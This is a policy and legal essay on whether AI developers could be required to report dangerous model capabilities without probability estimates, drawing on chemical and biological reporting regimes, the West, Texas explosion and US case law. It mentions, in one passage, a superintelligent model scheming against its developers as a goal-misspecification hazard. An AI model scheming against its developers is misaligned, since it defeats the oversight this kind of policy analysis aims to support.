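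OpenAI's decisions in 2026 followed the same pattern. In August, the company was rewriting its older Preparedness Framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The threshold concerns whether a model with the right tools and access can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. The definition does not include how many people would want to do this.

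The company assesses risk at the next stage, when it decides what to do with the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes safety reviews before a model moves from research to use by staff, and again before its public release. At each stage the company considers whether its protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. It has also introduced *safety cases*, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a given use. A company can make this judgement about risk without a numerical estimate of how likely misuse is.

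Feakins and colleagues find that AI safety cases mostly focus on tests around the time of release, whereas in industries such as aerospace the safety argument starts at the design stage and continues until the system is retired. The same criticism can apply to inventories. OpenAI's staged reviews partly address it, but an inventory that a developer completes once, just before release, would not, and a later checkpoint can make that inventory obsolete within weeks.

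Other companies had been no more precise about likelihood. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies and found none that expressed the risk it would tolerate as severity multiplied by probability. Nvidia had a formula that multiplied likelihood, severity and observability, but did not seem to apply it to any scenario. Cohere rated the likelihood of various harms from low to very high. Ten of the 12 scored 10% or less for monitoring changes outside the company, such as more capable attackers. Such changes make capability a worse proxy for risk. The scores are for written commitments, so a company may do more in practice.

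### Is an inventory free of judgement?

A hazard inventory, like a risk assessment, involves judgment. Some of its fields are purely factual. The number of attempts a model needed to complete a network attack, for example, doesn't depend on anyone's view of hospital security. But someone had to decide that network attacks belong on the list. Models can also write convincing apologies and plan long drives, and either ability could help a criminal, yet nobody proposes reporting those abilities to a national authority.

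The usual reasons for listing a capability are that the harm would be severe and that there is a believable route to it. Under OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, for example, the company tracks a capability if the risk from it is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and instantaneous or irremediable. Deciding whether a risk is plausible requires a rough judgement of likelihood. Measurability is a different kind of criterion, since being unable to test for a danger does not reduce it.

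Developers make different judgements about which hazards to list. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three tracked categories. Stelling and colleagues found that nine of the 12 companies they studied monitored between two and four areas of risk, and that most companies gave no reason for leaving others out. Cohere said it excluded radiological and nuclear risks and models that copy themselves because studies of how likely these are to lead to real harm were too immature. Cohere therefore kept hazards off its list because good likelihood estimates were lacking, even though that lack is the usual argument for having an inventory.

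The cut-off for severity is also a choice. OpenAI's governance framework covers harms such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. The definition of severe harm that Stelling and colleagues quote from OpenAI's preparedness work sets the threshold at thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A capability that could plausibly kill 500 people would meet OpenAI's first threshold but not its second.

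Feakins and colleagues raise a related problem with goal misspecification, where developers train a model towards a goal that isn't quite what they wanted. They ask whether misspecification becomes a hazardous event only once it could cause billions of dollars in damage, or only in a superintelligent model that is scheming against its developers. They also ask who should decide.

An inventory still requires judgement, but of a more manageable kind than a full risk assessment does. To list network attacks, lawmakers have to be persuaded that the capability could plausibly lead to serious harm, but they don't have to know whether the probability is 0.1% or 63%. They can also decide once, in public, for all developers, and revise the list when they turn out to be wrong. If each developer wrote its own list, a company could leave out the capabilities it wanted to hide.

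### The case for each form

The choice between a hazard inventory and a full risk assessment is part of an older debate about regulation. *Hazard-based* regulation bases legal consequences on what a thing can do, while *risk-based* regulation bases them on how likely it is to cause harm in actual use, and how much. A tiger in a secure cage, for example, is as much of a hazard as a loose one but a far smaller risk. The two approaches can therefore treat the same substance or machine quite differently.

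The main argument for basing rules on risk is that authorities have limited attention and money. An authority that knows the likelihood and severity of each harm can direct both to where they will prevent the most damage. If it knows only the hazards, it may spend heavily on a frightening capability that hardly anyone could use. Risk assessments also force people to write down their assumptions, as the hospital example did, so others can challenge them one by one.

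Koessler and colleagues suggest having different assessors estimate different steps, such as acquiring a biological weapon and releasing it, to make it harder for a company to steer the result. They also think regulators may have to produce their own estimates to check a company's. This would be difficult for an authority that has only just learned that a model exists.

An inventory is easier to check than a full risk assessment. An official who doubts that a model succeeded in six of ten attempts can ask for the logs or have someone run the test again. The developer can also send the inventory as soon as the test is finished, without waiting for a study of attackers. It also leaves someone other than the company that profits from the model to decide what risk the public should bear.

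How much it matters to leave out likelihood depends on the legal consequences of the finding. If a listed capability led to a ban, the public could lose a useful model because of an unlikely harm, and the objection that hazard-based rules are too strict would be serious. When the developer only has to file a report, a false alarm takes up some staff time at the company and the authority. Ignoring likelihood is therefore much easier to justify in a reporting duty than in a licensing system, though the justification weakens if the authority can restrict the model automatically once the report arrives.

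Critics also object that hazard lists treat trivial and grave dangers alike. The International Agency for Research on Cancer, for example, puts processed meat in the same group as tobacco smoking because the evidence that each causes cancer is strong. The grouping doesn't reflect how much cancer each one causes, though many people have read it that way. An AI inventory could have the same problem if it listed a model that can break into a small shop's network next to one that can help make a virus.

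Supporters can reply that lawmakers could add severity tiers without requiring estimates of likelihood. The lowest tier might cover harms limited to one organisation, the next tier might cover the loss of an essential service such as a hospital, and the highest might cover more than 50 deaths. Officials would then know which entries to read first. Developers could often place a capability in a tier fairly easily, because the severity of a harm depends less on what unknown people want to do than its likelihood does.

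I find this reply mostly convincing, though the tiers bring back some of the difficulty.

The same 32-step attack could hit a shop or a hospital, so somebody has to decide which target determines the tier. If the worst imaginable target always does, nearly every capability ends up in the top tier. Feakins and colleagues point out that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity would seem to be infinite. Tiers therefore need a rule that the harm must be plausible, which requires the same rough judgement of likelihood that went into the list.

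Tiers also can't rank hazards within a tier. A model that could help someone shut down hospitals and one that could help someone shut down water plants would both be in the middle tier, even if the attack on hospitals were a hundred times more likely. To rank them, an authority would still need a rough estimate of likelihood.

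## How do chemical and biological safety rules get hazards reported, and to whom?

Regulators of chemicals and biological research have had to rank hazards for decades. Four of their regimes differ in who judges likelihood, and one of the four largely omits that judgment.

| Regime | What starts the duty | What the reporter files | Who receives it | Who judges likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act, 1986 (in force) | Holding a hazardous chemical above a set quantity | Names, amounts and locations of chemicals | State commission, local committee and fire department | Nobody has to |
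| EU Seveso III Directive, 2012 (in force) | Holding dangerous substances above a set quantity, alone or added together | A notification from every covered site, and a safety report from the larger ones | The authority that each member state designates | The site's operator, to a limited extent |
| US Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, 2007 (lapsed in July 2023) | Holding a listed chemical above a set quantity | A declaration of holdings, then a vulnerability assessment from high-risk sites | Department of Homeland Security | Department of Homeland Security |
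| US policy on high-risk biological research, 2026 (being phased in) | Research that could make a biological agent more dangerous | A written statement, then a risk-benefit analysis | The federal agency that funds the research | Scientists and their institution, then a federal review body |

### Chemical inventories for local emergency services

Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act (EPCRA) after toxic releases in the United States and the 1984 disaster at Bhopal in India. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, writes in *West Fertilizer Company Fire and Explosion* (2016) that the law was meant to prepare local services for chemical emergencies and give the public access to information.

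A company checks its stock against a national list of 355 "extremely hazardous substances", each with a threshold between 1 and 10,000 pounds. If it has one of these on site at or above the threshold at any time, it must tell the state's emergency response commission and the local emergency planning committee. A much broader reporting duty covers about 500,000 hazardous chemicals, most of them with a threshold of 10,000 pounds. In both cases, staff can work out whether they must report by identifying the chemical and measuring how much is on site.

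Companies under the broader duty send an inventory by 1 March each year to the state commission, the local committee and the fire department, according to the Environmental Protection Agency's *Summary of EPCRA Regulations and Stakeholder Responsibilities* (2022). The more detailed form, Tier II, lists each chemical's name, its maximum and average daily amounts in ranges, and how and where the company stores it. The form has no field for the likelihood of a leak, a fire or a theft. US companies have therefore filed hazard inventories without likelihood estimates for more than thirty years.

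The same law separately requires companies to report incidents. When a covered chemical escapes, the company must notify the state commission and the local committee and follow up in writing. Congress required these reports in addition to the annual inventory, and neither substitutes for the other.

Local committees are supposed to turn the information into emergency plans. State commissions created about 3,500 planning districts, each with a committee that must include elected officials, police, firefighters, hospital staff, company representatives, community groups and the media. The plan has to cover evacuation, training and exercises, and a way to work out which area and how many people a release would probably affect, but it doesn't have to include an estimate of how likely the release is.

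A committee must include a site in its plan only if the site has one of the 355 extremely hazardous substances. A company could report 100,000 pounds of another hazardous chemical every year without its site ever being in the plan, although EPA has suggested that committees include such sites too.

EPA sets the lists and thresholds centrally, and local bodies get the inventories. States can add requirements, as EPA's *EPCRA Sections 311 and 312* (2022) notes, and they handle filing differently. Connecticut collects forms electronically but also has companies send them directly to the local committee and fire department, according to EPA. In Erie County, New York, one electronic entry serves the county committee, the fire departments and the state.

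Regulators can still consider likelihood when they choose which chemicals to cover. EPA's Risk Management Program, a related federal rule, makes companies with certain toxic or flammable substances describe worst-case releases and plan to prevent them. Congress told EPA to choose those substances by considering how severe the health effects of a release would be, how likely an accidental release was, and how many people it could expose. EPA weighs likelihood once, for a whole class of sites, and a company that holds a listed substance can't escape the rule by claiming that a release from its own tanks is improbable.

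The drawback is that a mistake in the list affects every site. Fertiliser-grade ammonium nitrate, which can explode in a fire, was not on the list of extremely hazardous substances, nor was it covered by EPA's Risk Management Program or a similar standard for workplaces. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board reports that the workplace regulator considered adding it in the late 1990s but gave up because of "resource constraints and other priorities".

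### Two tiers and an addition rule in Europe

The EU's Seveso III Directive, named after an Italian town that a chemical plant contaminated with dioxin in 1976, divides sites into two tiers by how much of each dangerous substance they hold. For chlorine, the lower tier starts at 10 tonnes and the upper tier at 25. The Directive's definitions, as reproduced by LawPlayer, apply the tiers to the whole location under one operator's control, so a company can't avoid the rules by spreading its stock over several buildings on one site.

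The operator of any covered site must notify its member state's designated authority of the substances on the site, their quantities and what the site does with them. An upper-tier operator must also submit a safety report that identifies possible major accidents and shows what it has done to prevent them. The upper-tier operator also plans for emergencies on the site and gives a designated authority the information to write an emergency plan for the area outside it.

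Many sites hold several dangerous substances, each in an amount too small to count. The Directive deals with this through an addition rule. The operator divides the quantity of each substance, *q*, by the threshold for that substance, *Q*, and adds up the results:

*q₁/Q₁ + *q₂/Q₂ + *q₃/Q₃ + … ≥ 1

The operator calculates the sum twice, first with the lower-tier thresholds and then with the upper-tier ones. The Directive covers the site if the lower-tier sum is 1 or more, and the operator must also write a safety report if the upper-tier sum is 1 or more.

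A hypothetical site holds 6 tonnes of chlorine and 10 tonnes of bromine. The lower-tier and upper-tier thresholds are 10 and 25 tonnes for chlorine, and 20 and 100 tonnes for bromine. Both quantities are below their lower-tier thresholds, but 6/10 + 10/20 = 1.1, which is above 1, so the operator has to notify the authority. With the upper-tier thresholds, the sum is 6/25 + 10/100 = 0.34, so the operator does not need a safety report. If the site grew to 20 tonnes of chlorine and 30 tonnes of bromine, the upper-tier sum would be 20/25 + 30/100 = 1.1, and the operator would need one.

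Operators do these sums separately for health hazards, physical hazards such as fire and explosion, and environmental hazards. Chlorine and bromine go into the same sum because both are toxic to inhale. Suppose instead that the site had 10 tonnes of bromine and 750 tonnes of ordinary ammonium nitrate fertiliser, which has a lower-tier threshold of 1,250 tonnes. The bromine would add 0.5 to the health sum, and the fertiliser would add 0.6 to the physical sum. Neither sum would reach 1, so the Directive would not apply.

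A site that exceeds a threshold for only a few weeks is not exempt, according to draft guidance from the European Commission (2016). This makes sense for a hazard-based trigger, because a tank can leak on any day it is full.

In the safety report, the fuller of the Directive's two reports, upper-tier operators must describe possible accidents and either their probability or the conditions under which they would occur. An operator with good failure data can estimate how often a valve will stick, but an operator without it doesn't have to give a probability. It can instead explain that the accident would require a stuck valve and a failed alarm at the same time, so the authority still knows what to inspect.

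The Directive also calls for member states to keep appropriate distances between dangerous sites and homes, but leaves the method to them. In 2016, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board described the UK's system, in which a local planning authority decides whether a site may store hazardous substances after taking advice from the national health and safety and environment agencies. The local authority can therefore decide what risk its residents should bear without having to work out the science by itself.

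### Firms declared, and the state judged the threat

EPCRA and Seveso mainly concern accidents. The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS), which the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) issued in 2007, dealt with deliberate misuse. They covered 322 chemicals that an attacker might release, steal or sabotage, and worked as follows:

1. A company compared its holdings with the threshold for each chemical, which depended on whether the worry was release, theft or sabotage.
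2. If it reached a threshold, it declared its holdings to DHS on an online form called a Top-Screen.
3. DHS either released the site from further duties or put it provisionally in one of four high-risk tiers.
4. A company with a high-risk site assessed how vulnerable the site was to attack, and DHS used this to set the final tier.
5. The company wrote a security plan, which DHS reviewed, checked in an on-site inspection and approved if it was good enough for the risk.

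This is the clearest example of a company reporting a hazard while the state judges the danger of misuse. The company had to know what was in its warehouse and how good its locks were, but it could leave the question of whether a terrorist group was looking for ammonium nitrate to a department with access to intelligence.

Most companies had little more to do after declaring their chemical stocks. By September 2015, DHS had received more than 50,000 of these declarations, called Top-Screens, and was regulating 3,182 high-risk sites, or roughly one for every sixteen forms. Some companies will have filed more than once, so the share of sites regulated was probably higher. DHS still screened out many sites without asking any of them to estimate how likely misuse was.

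DHS itself made little use of likelihood. It assigned sites to tiers mainly by the consequences of a successful attack, including an attack elsewhere with chemicals stolen from the site, and it added a threat factor only for sites with release hazards. DHS had access to intelligence and still ranked sites mostly by severity, so it would be odd to demand a better estimate of misuse from a fertiliser dealer.

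The regime no longer operates because its legal authority expired on 28 July 2023. The House of Representatives had passed an extension by 409 votes to 1, but one or more senators blocked a motion to consider it two days before the expiry (Congressional Research Service, *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security*, 2023). The rules stopped applying to about 3,300 high-risk sites, according to a government notice in Chemical Facility Security News' *CFATS Expiration Notice* (2023).

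The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of DHS that ran the program, is the central body responsible for preventing chemical terrorism, but it can no longer make companies declare chemicals or admit inspectors. CISA's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* still carried a notice of this in September 2025. The lapse did not affect EPCRA, so fire departments continued to receive inventories of many of the same chemicals.

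### Research that could make a pathogen more dangerous

Quantity is a poor trigger for reporting biological hazards, because a small sample of a virus can become a large one. US policy on *dual-use research*, which could do good but could also be misused, therefore starts from what an experiment might produce. Under policies issued in 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024, research institutions identified such work and notified the federal agency that funded it. They mostly looked for experiments on a limited list of pathogens.

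That system changed in 2025 and 2026. A May 2025 executive order required officials to replace it and suspended federal funding for research that might count as dangerous gain-of-function work, which makes a biological agent more harmful. The order also called for institutions to report such work even if it had no federal funding, as far as the law allowed, according to PolicyRisk. For a while, scientists had trouble knowing which rules applied. The National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, rescinded one of its own notices on the subject during the revision, according to the University of Maine's *Dual Use Research of Concern (DURC) and Pathogens with Enhanced Pandemic Potential*.

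The replacement came in July 2026. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, describes it as a move from listing pathogens to focusing on the potential consequences of research. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if significant harm to society could follow. The outcomes include making an agent spread more easily and making it resist treatment.

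Before applying for federal money, the lead scientist must decide whether the work might meet this definition and confirm the answer in writing. If it might, the scientist and a committee at the institution do an initial risk-benefit analysis. A proposal that the agency is considering for funding then needs a full assessment and a plan to keep the work from meeting the definition. The agency passes these to a single federal review body, which normally has 90 days to recommend whether the research should go ahead.

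Scientists have a separate duty if they discover that research already under way may meet the banned definition. They must stop immediately and notify the funding agency within 24 hours. This duty applies even if nobody has fallen ill and nothing has escaped from the laboratory, so it is close to a capability notification for AI.

The policy's likelihood test is mostly about whether an experiment will produce a dangerous outcome, rather than whether someone will misuse the result. An experiment has "the potential" for a dangerous outcome if experts in the field would expect that outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood". Outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely don't count. A virologist can often judge whether a mutation will help a virus spread without knowing how many people would like to steal the result. Police and intelligence agencies can inform the review body later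 about people who might do so.

Scientists have a much stronger incentive to answer no under this policy than companies have to hide a chemical under EPCRA. A scientist who admits that an experiment is dangerous gain-of-function research loses the funding for it, while a company that lists its ammonia just has to fill in a form. The policy allows the review body to audit up to a quarter of the negative answers each year, and an institution that hides such work could lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

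It is too early to tell whether this works. Institutions have until January 2027 to set up their committees, and the 2025 suspension continues until agencies have issued guidance and the review process exists. The committee requirement and the suspension are both conditions of funding. Institutions with federal life-science money must report their privately funded work of this kind once a year, but private laboratories without such money are only strongly encouraged to follow similar procedures. The U.S. Government policy acknowledges that stopping the privately funded research would require a new law.

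Local bodies have almost no role in this process. The policy encourages institutions to include local community members on their committees, but it does not require notifications to go to a city's health department or hospitals.

### What the filings did in West, Texas

On the evening of 17 April 2013, a fire broke out at the West Fertilizer Company in the town of West, Texas. Volunteer firefighters went to put it out. About 30 tons of ammonium nitrate then exploded, killing 12 emergency responders and three members of the public and injuring more than 260 people, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Chemical Safety Board to Vote on Final Report* (2016).

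The U.S. Chemical Safety Board obtained the company's EPCRA forms for 2000 to 2012, which went to the fire department, the county's planning committee and the state health department. The Board found that every year the company had reported its anhydrous ammonia, a toxic gas that farmers use as fertiliser. The company reported ammonium nitrate only on the 2012 form, although it had 80,000 to 120,000 pounds of it at the time of the explosion, up to twelve times the reporting threshold. If that form covered the 2012 calendar year, it was not due until 1 March 2013, less than seven weeks before the fire.

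The county's emergency plan did not include the site, even though the company had filed reports on its ammonia. The company had 34,000 pounds of it, 68 times the amount that should have triggered planning. County officials thought the site fell under an exemption for fertiliser that retailers sell to their final customers, and they said the state had agreed. But the exemption did not apply to planning for extremely hazardous substances such as ammonia, and it did not cover chemicals that the company blended to make fertiliser. The company was also not on the attendance list for any meeting the committee had held in more than 21 years.

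The company never sent DHS a Top-Screen, although it held up to 60 times the 2,000 pounds of ammonium nitrate that required one. DHS did not know about the ammonium nitrate until the explosion. A Texas state office had a form that listed the chemical, but nobody had connected the state and federal systems. The company had filed a risk management plan for its ammonia with EPA. The plan listed toxic releases, equipment failure and earthquakes as major hazards but left out fire and explosion, and the Board found no evidence that the county committee or the fire department had received it.

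More complete filings might have helped. The Board argues that a DHS inspector might have noticed that the company stored its ammonium nitrate in wooden bins that could burn, and prompted it to make changes. This is plausible but uncertain, because DHS inspected sites for security against attackers, and an inspection was unlikely unless the company was classed as high-risk.

The company had, however, told the fire department how much ammonium nitrate was on site and where. Some of the firefighters knew the chemical was there but didn't expect it to explode. They were worried about the ammonia tanks, which they had practised dealing with, and had never held a drill for an ammonium nitrate fire.

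The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found several reasons for this. The department had no plan for a fire at the site, and nobody had to make sure that it inspected the building or held a drill after receiving the form. The standard guidebook for emergency crews was written for transport accidents and gave no specific advice on handling the fertiliser at a fixed site. Training and reference materials did not adequately warn responders that the chemical could detonate in a fire, the Board's lead investigator said, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *West Report Calls for OSHA, EPA Regulatory Changes* (2016). Some of the company's employees didn't know this either.

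The firefighters that evening needed to know that the pile of ammonium nitrate could detonate once it was on fire, and to have decided beforehand when to leave. The Board thought that a plan might have led them to stand back and let the building burn if nobody inside was in danger. A probability would have been of little use to them, and an estimate that ammonium nitrate stores rarely explode might have made them more willing to go in.

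Europe's rules might not have covered the ammonium nitrate either. The top estimate of 120,000 pounds is about 54 tonnes, or 4% of the Seveso lower-tier threshold for ordinary ammonium nitrate fertiliser. If the same stock had failed to meet the fertiliser specification, however, the thresholds would have been 10 tonnes for the lower tier and 50 for the upper tier, so the company would have needed a safety report. Regulators can therefore learn little from the amount of a chemical until somebody has correctly identified its hazards.

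### Were other filings complete, and did anyone use them?

West is a single site, and the Board examined it because it had exploded, so its failures can't be used to estimate how often forms are missing or unused nationally. But there were signs of a wider problem. A month after the explosion, a trade association for agricultural retailers warned its members that EPA had cited companies like theirs for incomplete inventories, and reminded them to report fertilisers they blended. Another industry group, The Fertilizer Institute, wanted to abolish the retail exemption so that everyone would report.

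The DHS records had a different weakness because they included only sites that companies had reported. In March 2014 they listed 1,351 US sites with ammonium nitrate above the screening thresholds. A year earlier, they would have left out the fertilizer plant in West, Texas. To find missing reports, an authority needs a separate source, such as another agency's inventory or a supplier's sales records, and someone assigned to compare it with the reports.

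EPA responded partly by holding 32 training workshops for local planning committees in five states from May to September 2014, which 1,340 people attended. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board also wanted EPA to publish clear guidance on the retail exemption, since companies, the county and apparently the state had all misread it.

Getting local services to use the forms proved harder. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* covers a recommendation that West's fire department write procedures for planning ahead at sites with hazardous materials. The Board later closed the recommendation under its category for unacceptable action or no response. A volunteer department may have neither the time nor the expertise for such work, and no federal agency regulates municipal fire departments. Officials in Erie County appear to have recognised the limits of paperwork, and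 the county's *Tier Two Reporting (SARA Title III)* encourages companies to build a relationship with their fire department before an emergency and to add a site map so that crews can find the chemicals quickly.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Chemical reporting works as well as it does because chemicals can be weighed. Two inspectors who weigh the same pile of fertiliser will get nearly the same answer, and its weight doesn't depend on how hard the company tries to measure it. A model's measured capability depends on how much effort testers put into eliciting it, so a legal capability threshold needs rules about elicitation, and no chemical threshold has such rules.

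AI reporting has no counterpart to the addition rule either. The Directive can add chlorine and bromine together because it divides the quantity of each by a threshold in tonnes for the same type of hazard. Nobody knows how to add a model's ability to find software flaws to its ability to write deceptive emails, though an attacker could combine the two. A model just below both thresholds could be more dangerous than one just above either of them. Computing power can be measured, and some laws use it to decide which developers to regulate, but it is an input to a model and can't show whether the model has a particular ability.

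Chemicals are also kept at a particular site, so EPCRA can require that inventories go to the fire department that would respond, and a planner can draw a circle around a tank and count the people inside. A model that can take over a hospital's network threatens hospitals wherever attackers can reach them, however far they are from the data centre. The fire department nearest the developer's office has no special reason to know about the model, so it is unclear which local bodies should be told of a capability, and by whom.

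Stealing a model also differs from stealing a chemical. If someone steals a ton of ammonium nitrate, the dealer has a ton less and may notice, but someone who steals a model's weights takes a copy and leaves the original in place. That copy can be copied thousands of times, so an inventory of where the developer keeps its model would soon be incomplete and wouldn't show how many people could use it.

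The ammonium nitrate form in West also referred to a substance whose dangers specialists had known for generations. An ammonium nitrate explosion had devastated Texas City in 1947. A firefighter who looked up the chemical could in principle have learned what it might do, even if the guidance was poor. With a new AI model, people outside the company may first learn that a dangerous ability exists from the developer's report. No established safety sheet covers it, so the report has to explain what the finding means for the people who might have to respond. It also has to arrive sooner than a yearly form would, because a developer can produce a more capable version within weeks.

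The rules for biological research are a closer match for AI than the chemical rules. The duty to report starts with a finding, applies to any quantity of material, and can require notice within a day. A dangerous result can also spread as information, without anyone moving a sample. But the work happens at an identifiable institution, usually under a named scientist, and the government can enforce the duty by withdrawing research grants. Losing a grant would matter little to a company that funds its models with revenue and private investment.

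The 2026 biology policy also does not cover most of the overlap between biology and AI. It does not ban purely computational research, even to design new biological agents, unless a country, institution or person of concern is involved. The policy applies once a scientist proposes to make a dangerous agent resulting from such research, and it assigns a White House group to monitor developments in the overlap. Under this policy, a developer that found its model could design a more dangerous virus would not have to notify anyone until somebody applied for federal money to build one.

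## Can the law require a report when no probability is known?

Suppose a legislature closed this gap with a law requiring developers to report any model that can take over a company network without a human operator. The developer in the earlier example might refuse and argue in court that the government has no grounds to demand a report until somebody shows that misuse is likely. In the United States this argument would probably fail, because governments need much weaker evidence to demand information than to restrict what a company does. The developer would do better to argue that the government is forcing it to state opinions, though the strength of that argument depends on what the law requires the developer to write.

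### Demanding information and restricting conduct

In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court let the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) require salt producers to file reports showing how they were complying with an earlier order. The FTC did not have to suspect anyone of disobeying that order. An agency can ask for information just because it wants assurance that companies are following the law, as long as it has authority over the subject, its demand is not too indefinite, and the information is reasonably relevant.

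An agency usually has to prove more to restrict conduct than to require a report. *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980) concerned benzene, a chemical that causes leukaemia at high exposures. The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had cut the permitted level in the air from 10 parts per million to 1. It had good evidence about much higher exposures but little about exposures near the old limit. The Supreme Court struck down the new limit. In the main opinion, Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that OSHA first had to find that workers faced a "significant risk". As rough markers, he wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of water is clearly not significant, while a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly inhaling petrol vapour might well be.

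Stevens wrote that even if OSHA could not justify a lower limit, it could still require monitoring and medical tests for workers exposed below the limit it had set. The results would show whether OSHA's assumptions were right and might give it the evidence to tighten the limit later. Capability notifications could likewise help an authority test its assumptions and gather evidence when it does not yet know whether a model needs restricting.

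The "significant risk" requirement came from OSHA's statute, so Congress can set a lower standard in other laws. The Toxic Substances Control Act lets EPA make companies test a chemical that "may present" an unreasonable risk. In *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. EPA* (1988), which concerned 2-ethylhexanoic acid, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that EPA needed only a "more-than-theoretical" basis for suspecting that the chemical was toxic enough, and human exposure great enough, to create an unreasonable risk. The court rejected the manufacturers' argument that EPA first had to show that people were more likely than not exposed to the chemical. EPA could infer exposure from how companies made and used it, and even a single exposure could be enough.

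Banning a chemical under the same Act was much harder. In 1991 another appeals court threw out most of EPA's ban on asbestos, a known carcinogen, partly because the agency had not shown that milder measures would be inadequate. But this difference is only a tendency, because some statutes allow restrictions on thin evidence. In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), the D.C. Circuit upheld limits on lead in petrol without requiring proof of actual harm, because Congress had let EPA act against fuel additives that "will endanger" public health.

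The Toxic Substances Control Act also imposes a duty similar to a capability notification. A company must tell EPA immediately if it obtains information that reasonably supports the conclusion that its chemical presents a "substantial risk". EPA's 1978 guidance treated effects such as cancer as so serious that the chemical's presence on the market was enough evidence of exposure. Companies had to judge how good the evidence of harm was, but did not have to estimate how many people would fall ill.

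These rules apply fairly well to AI if capability replaces toxicity and access replaces exposure. The completed attacks in AISI's simulation provide more than a theoretical basis for suspecting that a model could help someone take over a real network, whereas a researcher's hunch that next year's model might do it does not. But a toxic chemical can poison people without anyone intending it, while the hospital in the example is in danger only if somebody decides to attack it. American courts have disagreed about how agencies should treat that kind of decision.

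### Attacks whose probability nobody can calculate

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires US federal agencies to study the significant environmental effects of a project before they approve it. In 2001 the utility Pacific Gas and Electric applied for a licence to store spent nuclear fuel at its Diablo Canyon plant in California. A local group, San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, wanted the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to consider the effects of a terrorist attack on the site. The NRC refused because it thought an attack was too remote a consequence of granting a licence, and that studying one would be meaningless because nobody could determine the risk. It added that NEPA does not require worst-case analysis and that a public process was the wrong place to discuss security.

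In *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2006), the Ninth Circuit rejected all four of the NRC's reasons for not studying attacks. It held that an agency can study likely methods of attack, a site's weak points and the possible consequences without knowing the numerical probability of an attack. The NRC itself had proposed in 1983 to use scenarios and expert judgement for hazards with little data, including sabotage. The agency was also conducting a "top to bottom" review of security against the same attacks that it considered too speculative to study.

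Likelihood still mattered under the judges' ruling. The NRC had to look hard at the consequences of an attack if the risk of one was "not insignificant", and deciding whether it was takes at least a rough judgement of likelihood, much as listing a hazard does.

Pacific Gas and Electric then asked the Supreme Court to review the ruling. The Department of Justice's brief, *Pacific Gas & Elec. Co. v. San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace*, stated one of the questions as whether the NRC had to consider an attack even if the risk was "not sufficiently quantifiable to be meaningful". The Court declined to hear the case in 2007.

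The NRC's second attempt is an example of such a study. Its staff chose "plausible" attack scenarios using information from federal agencies and the intelligence community, kept the details secret, and estimated the radiation dose that people might receive. According to *San Luis Obispo Mothers v. NRC* (2011), the staff could not readily quantify the probability of an attack but assessed it qualitatively as acceptable. The Ninth Circuit let this analysis stand.

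The Third Circuit, another appeals court, had reached the opposite result in *New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2009). New Jersey wanted the NRC to study an aircraft attack on the Oyster Creek plant before renewing the plant's licence for 20 years, and the court held that NEPA did not require the study. The judges reasoned that an attack would involve a crime by someone outside the plant and a failure by every agency responsible for preventing it, and that the NRC had no control over the airspace. They compared the NRC to fertiliser makers, whom courts had not held liable when terrorists used their product in bombs.

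Legal Planet's *NEPA and terrorism* (2009) described this as a split between the two circuits. They did split on causation, but they were closer on unquantified danger. The Third Circuit accepted that an agency cannot escape its duty merely by asserting that a risk is unquantifiable, but it required New Jersey to show that the NRC could evaluate the danger more meaningfully than it already had. The NRC had previously concluded that the risk of sabotage was small and that the damage would be no worse than that from a severe accident, and New Jersey had no evidence to the contrary.

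In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Supreme Court moved the law towards the Third Circuit's view. The Court held that an agency approving an 88-mile railway to carry oil out of a remote part of Utah did not have to study the effects of drilling more oil at one end or refining it at the other. It also told judges to give agencies substantial deference in NEPA cases. The Court did not discuss terrorism or overrule the Ninth Circuit's 2006 decision. But that decision gave the NRC's position little deference and refused to apply the strict causation test that the Third Circuit used, so a group that wanted to force an agency to study deliberate attacks would now have a much weaker case.

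*Seven County* does not affect the part of the 2006 decision that matters most for AI, which is that people can describe an attack usefully without calculating its probability. The decision applies to AI only as reasoning, because NEPA binds federal agencies and never made a company report anything. The causation rules in the New Jersey case limit only what an agency has to study under one statute, so they don't stop Congress from requiring developers to report. Courts did not make fertiliser manufacturers pay for the bombings, yet the federal chemical security rules still made companies declare large stocks of ammonium nitrate. A developer also controls its own model and safeguards, whereas the NRC had no control over the airspace above Oyster Creek.

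### Facts and opinions under the First Amendment

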